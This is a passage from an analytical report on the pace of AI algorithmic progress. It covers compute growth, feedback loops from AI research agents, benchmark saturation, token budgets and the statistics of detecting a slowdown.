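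Lead times matter less if companies build faster or investors become more confident. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, compared with the usual one to two years. Revenue has also grown faster than many investors could have expected. Todd finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized 8-fold in 2026. But local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

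A full stop in compute growth would be more serious because some methods only pay off at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, further improvements to algorithms do nothing until training runs grow. If this were literally true, the halving time would become infinite, however many researchers kept working. The experiments at fixed small scale suggest a milder effect, with halving times of 18 to 21 months when data are included. Researchers would also have a strong reason to look for methods that suit a fixed budget.

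### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues calculate how slower compute growth would affect METR's task time horizon. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments. If a company divides its compute between training and experiments in steady proportions, both sources of improvement grow in proportion to its total compute. Because the time horizon and OpenAI's compute each grew at a roughly constant rate until 2025, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

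This conclusion depends on a steady relationship between training compute and the time horizon when algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues tested that relationship on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores. On logarithmic axes, a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, and 95 percent after they corrected for how each developer balanced model size against data. With ten times the compute, the horizon was about 2.8 times as long.

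Two model families are limited evidence, and the line levels off slightly among the largest models. The slope also fits recent progress badly, because it implies that effective compute would have to grow about 160-fold a year for the time horizon to double every 3.6 months. More likely, reinforcement learning has changed how much the time horizon lengthens with each increase in compute.

The projected delays are based on OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Models would reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay would be seven years. If returns to compute diminish as results from the largest models suggest, the delay for week-long tasks would be seven years instead of two. These calculations start from the old seven-month doubling time for task length, so the dates are now too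 late, but the delays show how much a slowdown can matter when it affects both training and research.

The model assumes that research labor is never the constraint, so it excludes the possibility that AI systems doing research could accelerate progress. If the model includes human researchers, halving compute growth cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. Including AI agents that can replace scarce labor could change the result much more.

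### AI agents as researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where their performance remains uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents complete 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. Within that average, they succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the systems that serve models. Agents are also getting better at choosing what to do. In a comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

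Success on tasks does not translate directly into faster progress. If agents took over half of a researcher's work and did it instantly, the researcher could finish projects at most twice as fast. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that the overall pace of research will probably not keep up with its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

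Optimizing a known method may still be much easier for agents than inventing a new one. Cunningham and colleagues report that in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. They also think it plausible that agents will keep improving algorithms on benchmarks while remaining less effective at major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in new environments. One possible reason, given in *Lossy self-improvement*, is that agents optimize a single metric well, while the best researchers have to make many ideas work together.

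These weaknesses make full automation less likely in the near term, but they are weak evidence for a long halving time. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance also falls when someone filters data better, tunes a training recipe or finds a mistake in an experiment. Agents can help with all of these without inventing anything as important as the Transformer.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI assistance is already speeding up progress substantially. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the company's roughly twofold speedup. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent a further speedup. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained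 rate before AI contributed much.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because of Anthropic's redactions. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that the company was about to go public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR took no payment for the assessment, but the proportion attributable to AI is still a judgment, and METR thinks other factors contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

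### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Better models help researchers, who then build better models. If this loop is strong enough, progress speeds up even with no growth in staff or compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities would go to infinity in finite time. In their calibration, acceleration sustains itself if

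r × u × 6.5 > 1

where u is the proportional rise in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the ECI. The 6.5 is the number of points gained from a 2.7-fold rise in effective compute, equivalent to 15 points for a tenfold rise. With r at 1, each point has to add about 15 percent to research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is 9 percent or less for each point a model gains in score. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI assistance had little clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. That would give the feedback loop a strength of about 0.56, where 1 is self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, which would make both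 estimates lower.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Survey evidence makes this plausible. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply a loop strength of 0.14 to 0.28 if the same 16 points produced them. Naam also argues that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to do so.

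The best reply is that the help became substantial only recently, so an average over 16 points understates the recent gain. If research effort doubled over only the last five points, the gain was about 15 percent a point, right at the threshold. METR's finding of a twofold speedup also came after Naam wrote. The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on r. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, r is about 2 and the threshold drops to 7 percent. But each tenfold rise in compute would then be worth fewer points, which would push the threshold back up to around 14 percent.

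For the slow case, though, it hardly matters whether the loop can sustain itself. A weak loop still adds research effort as models improve. If L is the strength of the loop, and neither staff nor experiment compute grows at all, efficiency eventually grows at

L × growth in training compute / (1 − L)

measured in logarithms. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a strength of 0.1 gives an efficiency gain of 1.2 times a year, about the slow rate. A strength of 0.2 gives 1.5 times, a halving time of 21 months. So even Naam's estimate of the loop could produce the slow case or something faster without any other growth in research inputs. The calculation does assume that agents can make up for missing experiments, which may be false if every promising idea still needs a large test run.

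Parallel work also has limits, because agents may duplicate one another's work or wait for the same experiment. If λ is 0.5, a tenfold increase in effort speeds up progress only 3.2-fold. But human researchers have the same problem, so estimates of r from past growth already include it. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI, almost the same as the value Cunningham and colleagues use.

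The time needed to train and test each new generation sets another limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth cannot become infinite unless the time each cycle takes quickly approaches zero. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so this limit leaves room for a large acceleration. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly argues that a shortage of data would slow the process but probably not stop it from accelerating. The halving time can therefore be well under three years even if an explosion is unlikely.

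### Inputs that would change first

Because efficiency follows cumulative effort, a lasting slowdown in research inputs should appear before the halving time lengthens. Four inputs are worth following.

| Input | Recent evidence | Sign of a move toward the slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending, adjusted for input prices | Staff at leading laboratories grew 2 to 3 times a year from 2023 to 2025 | Growth in effort falls to about 25 percent a year |
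| Compute for experiments | About 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | Companies shift compute to training while the total grows slowly |
| New AI chips | World capacity doubles every 7 months | Yearly additions stop growing |
| Success of automated research | 46 percent on OpenAI's two- to four-hour tasks | Success rates stall, or rise without any gain in training efficiency |

Research spending needs adjusting for price changes because chips get cheaper while salaries may rise. No suitable price index exists for AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies publish their own along with their total research spending. They also want figures on how much compute goes to AI agents. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1 percent, and its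 growth alone does not show how much total research effort increased.

Chip additions are an earlier sign of a slowdown than total capacity. When capacity grows 3.3-fold in a year, chips less than a year old provide about 70 percent of the computing power. If companies went on adding the same computing power every year and retired nothing, capacity would grow 1.7-fold in the first year, 1.4-fold in the second and 1.2-fold by the fourth. Growth in experiment compute would then be near the slow-case level, unless companies gave experiments a larger share of capacity.

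An informative way to test automated research would be to have agents try, every few months, to match recent human training methods that are too new to be in their training data. If the agents achieved a growing share of those methods' gains, they would be adding useful research effort even if budgets stopped rising. If they only completed a larger number of routine tasks, and the compute needed for a fixed capability fell no faster, the extra effort would be producing little and the estimate of r would have to be lowered.

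## Telling slower algorithmic progress from other causes of a flat chart

Slower algorithmic progress is one of several things that could flatten a chart of the best AI models' scores. Training runs might be growing more slowly, the test might have run out of hard questions, or developers might be holding back their best models. These causes affect different charts, so researchers can usually tell them apart by comparing several charts, but they need a year or more of data.

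### The frontier and the compute for a fixed score

More training compute and better methods both raise the best score, but only better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed score. The table assumes that the compute-halving time is eight months today and that tenfold more compute adds about 12 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the table, training compute grows fivefold a year, or 2.2-fold in the cases where its growth slows.

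| What changes | Rise in the best score per year | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed score | Time for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute to match today's leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 points | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| Algorithmic progress slows | 9 to 10 points | 1.2 times | 10 to 13 years |
| Compute growth slows | 9 to 10 points | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| Both slow | 5 points | 1.2 times | 10 to 13 years |

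The last column assumes that the follower has fixed compute and does not distill the leader's model. A frontier chart looks the same whether algorithmic progress or compute growth has slowed. A chart of the compute needed to reach a fixed score can distinguish the two. Over two years, that compute falls about 1.5-fold if algorithmic progress has slowed and 8-fold if compute growth has slowed instead. Researchers need both charts because the second cannot show whether compute growth has slowed.

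*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) shows how little a frontier chart can depend on algorithms. Mertens and colleagues analyzed 809 models released from late 2022 to early 2025. Efficiency common to all developers improved 7.5-fold, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, faster than in the eight-month case. But the training compute of the best model rose about 5,000-fold, enough to explain the whole rise in the top score. With slow algorithmic progress, effective compute at the frontier would have grown by 3.8 orders of magnitude instead of 4.6. The 5,000-fold figure relies on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, but scaling was still the main factor when Mertens and colleagues left such estimates out.

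Fixed-score charts also avoid a problem with the scale of capability indexes. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks may show which model is better without showing by how much. If so, a bend in a capability index could come from the scale rather than the models. A fixed-score chart depends only on whether a model reaches the chosen score, and its vertical axis is compute, where a factor of two means the same thing at every level.

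### Saturated benchmarks

Scores near 100 percent barely move even when models improve quickly. In the fit by Mertens and colleagues, a tenfold increase in effective compute raises a score of 50 percent to 69 percent, but a score of 95 percent only to 97.7 percent.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically tied and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. They measure this with

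S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. S approaches 1 as the top scores become indistinguishable. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, which they class as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how the paper estimates the error. To keep very large tests from dominating, the paper treats a test of 400 questions as if it had only 20, the square root of 400. If the best model scores 92 percent on such a test and the fifth-best scores 88, S is 0.84. Counting all 400 questions lowers S to 0.03. The ranking of benchmarks changes little between the two methods, but only 18 percent of benchmarks stay in the same category, so the ranking is more reliable than the count of 29.

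A tie between leading models well below a test's maximum score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, is harder to interpret. If the models are stuck at 40 percent on one test but still improving on others, the cause is probably that test or the skill it measures. A general slowdown is more likely if they are stuck on many tests that all have room for higher scores. The four private benchmarks in the sample were about as saturated as the public ones, so hiding the questions may not do much to prevent saturation, but larger tests stayed useful for longer.

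METR's older task suite reached its limit in 2026, as The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported, while models kept improving on METR's newer, harder tasks. An easy test can still measure compute efficiency, because the compute needed to score 90 percent can keep falling after the best score stops rising.

### A fixed answer budget

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may use on each task. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, tests how this limit affects the apparent speed of progress. It measures the length of cybersecurity task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. The best current models manage about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Older models gain less from the larger budget, so the trend over the past year is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million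 tokens.

The small answer budget lowers the slope by 37 or 38 percent. A drop from the eight-month rate of algorithmic progress to the slow rate would lower the slope of a frontier chart by only 31 to 33 percent. A small answer budget alone could therefore produce the whole apparent slowdown.

The distortion grows as models improve because they can take on longer tasks, which need more tokens. AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed to complete a task rose roughly as human working time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. If the time horizon grows tenfold a year, evaluators have to raise the token budget five- to tenfold a year to keep the limit equally loose, unless newer models need fewer tokens for the same task. A fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. On one simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.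 The relationship varies a lot between tasks, and AISI has tested it only in cybersecurity and software engineering.

Other benchmarks respond very differently to a larger budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the usual budgets on five of them in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain |
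|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

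On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while newer ones generally kept gaining as the budget grew. A fixed budget is most misleading in this case because it cuts off more of the newer models' gains, but the test used only 12 problems. On HealthBench, all six models had leveled off within the usual budget, so the budget doesn't explain flat scores there.

Larger token budgets can also hide a real slowdown. Tripling the tokens roughly doubles the time horizon of the best current models, according to AISI's figures. If progress slowed until the horizon doubled only every 5.3 months at a constant budget, but evaluators tripled the budget every year, the chart would still show the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

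Evaluators should therefore compare old and new models at the same budgets, over a wide range. METR's review of capability metrics accepts a single fixed budget where scores level off at low spending, but not where they keep rising. AISI capped its budget at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, models succeeded too often for it to calculate their time horizons.

The cost of reaching a fixed score can also level off while models are still learning to do new tasks. McFadyen and colleagues examined six benchmarks for this. Newer models solved more tasks on all six, but the number of tokens they used on tasks they could solve fell on only four.

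### False alarms from missing or smaller models

Developers test their strongest models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). A constant delay between training and release moves the public line to the right without changing its slope. If the delay grows by about four months every year, the public slope falls by a third, as much as it would in a move from the eight-month case to the slow one. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment of Anthropic, METR found a steeper trend than Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

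Leaving out a type of model can also make a chart look flat. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which arrived during the last of the three periods their data cover. Nearly all the gain in shared efficiency came between the first and second periods. The estimate did not improve between the second and third, whose midpoints are about nine months apart, although at the eight-month rate it should have doubled. The estimates were also too noisy to show that progress had stopped.

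The frontier also flattens when a developer chooses to train a smaller model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If tenfold more compute adds 8 to 12 points, training GPT-5 with as much compute as Grok 4 might have added 6 to 8 points, or five to seven months of progress at the current rate. A fixed-score chart shows this reduction in compute, but a frontier chart does not. Annualizing the one-month change from this single pair, however, would give an absurd gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times a year.

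The end of a one-time gain can also be mistaken for slower algorithmic progress. *Over eight months of progress in two* raises the possibility that Claude Mythos Preview had such a gain, since Anthropic may have trained it with more compute than the company's earlier trend implied. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic has not disclosed the compute. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute, but METR's trend showed no such slowdown by November 2026.

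A trend that mixes scores from different versions of an index could also bend solely because the index changed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page lists a switch to a Bayesian model for its capabilities index on November 4, 2026. Earlier revisions moved Gemini 3 Pro's score from 154.0 to 153.1, a difference equal to nearly a month of progress at the current rate.

### Fast catch-up despite slow algorithms

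Distillation is the biggest problem for the comparison in the first table, because it can make the compute needed to reach a fixed score fall quickly even while algorithms improve slowly. If the frontier also flattens, the data look exactly as they would if algorithms were improving quickly and compute growth had slowed.

If the frontier has flattened while the training compute of the leading models still grows fivefold a year, slower compute growth cannot be the cause. Removing distilled models from the fixed-score chart would also help identify the cause, but companies often do not disclose how they trained a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* raises the possibility that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, so even record-setting models may have to be excluded.

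Training for particular tests causes a similar distortion. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a mathematics benchmark, shared efficiency improved 11-fold, compared with 7.5-fold in the original analysis. Individual models also varied far more in efficiency on that benchmark, which suggests that some developers had targeted mathematics. Large efficiency gains on popular tests are poor evidence of general progress if gains are small on tests developers have had little reason to target.

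Researchers should hold constant both the score and the computation a model uses per answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which smaller models outperform larger ones on hard reasoning tasks when given extra, well-allocated computation.

The most convincing public evidence of slower algorithmic progress would be that the best models' scores rose more slowly while training compute kept growing, and that the compute undistilled models need to reach a fixed score barely fell. Both trends would have to hold on unsaturated tests, with the same generous answer budget for every model.

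### How long detection takes

Suppose researchers know the training compute of n models, released evenly over W years, and have adjusted for differences in capability. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compute needed against release date. If models from the same date typically differ by s orders of magnitude, the standard error of the slope is about

s√12 / (W√n).

The √12 appears because dates spread evenly over W years have a standard deviation of W/√12. With ten usable models a year, n is 10W, so doubling the observation period cuts the error by a factor of 2.8.

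The eight-month case gains 0.45 orders of magnitude a year, and the middle of the slow case gains about 0.09. Separating them by two standard errors requires a standard error of about 0.18, which takes 2.1 years to reach if s is 0.5. Separating the slow case from the tenfold case takes 1.1 years.

The value of 0.5 is only illustrative. After adjusting for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency needs 1/41 as much compute as one at the 10th. If the distribution is normal, s is about 0.63. Frontier models may vary less than this broad sample of mostly open-weight models.

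Differences between developers add to the scatter. The most efficient developer in the study needed about 60 times less compute than the baseline group of small developers, and the estimates for the ten named developers have a standard deviation of 0.46 orders of magnitude. If researchers cannot correct for these differences, s rises to about 0.78.

Models released together provide less independent evidence because they often share data and methods. OpenAI, for example, released three versions of GPT-5.6 on the same day. If models come in groups of three and half of the variance in their efficiency is common to the group, ten models provide as much information as five independent ones.

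| Assumptions, with ten models a year | Slow or eight-month case | Slow or tenfold case |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| s = 0.63, from the spread within developers | 2.4 years | 1.3 years |
| s = 0.78, with differences between developers | 2.8 years | 1.5 years |
| s = 0.78, with releases in groups of three | 3.5 years | 1.9 years |

Even after these periods, if progress really were slow, the data would have only about a 50 percent chance of ruling out the faster case. Raising that chance to 80 percent would require periods about a quarter longer. The frontier may also produce fewer than ten usable models a year. Epoch AI counts 13 record-setting reasoning models in 21 months, and outsiders lack reliable compute figures for many of them.

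A changing mix of developers is worse than random scatter, because collecting more models does not remove the error it causes. If the developers in the second half of a two-year sample are on average twice as efficient as those in the first half, the fitted slope rises by 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. A halving time of three to four years would then look like about one year. Following the same developers throughout avoids this but leaves fewer models.

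The calculation also assumes that researchers know when the slowdown began, but they have to estimate the date, and estimates can differ between charts. Epoch AI dates the 2024 acceleration to April on its capabilities index and to October on METR's time horizon. In simulations with about 60 models a year, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* detected a doubling in the pace of capability growth within two or three months at moderate noise. But its method often detected accelerations that had not happened, and Epoch AI did not describe the April 2024 acceleration until late 2025, more than a year and a half later.
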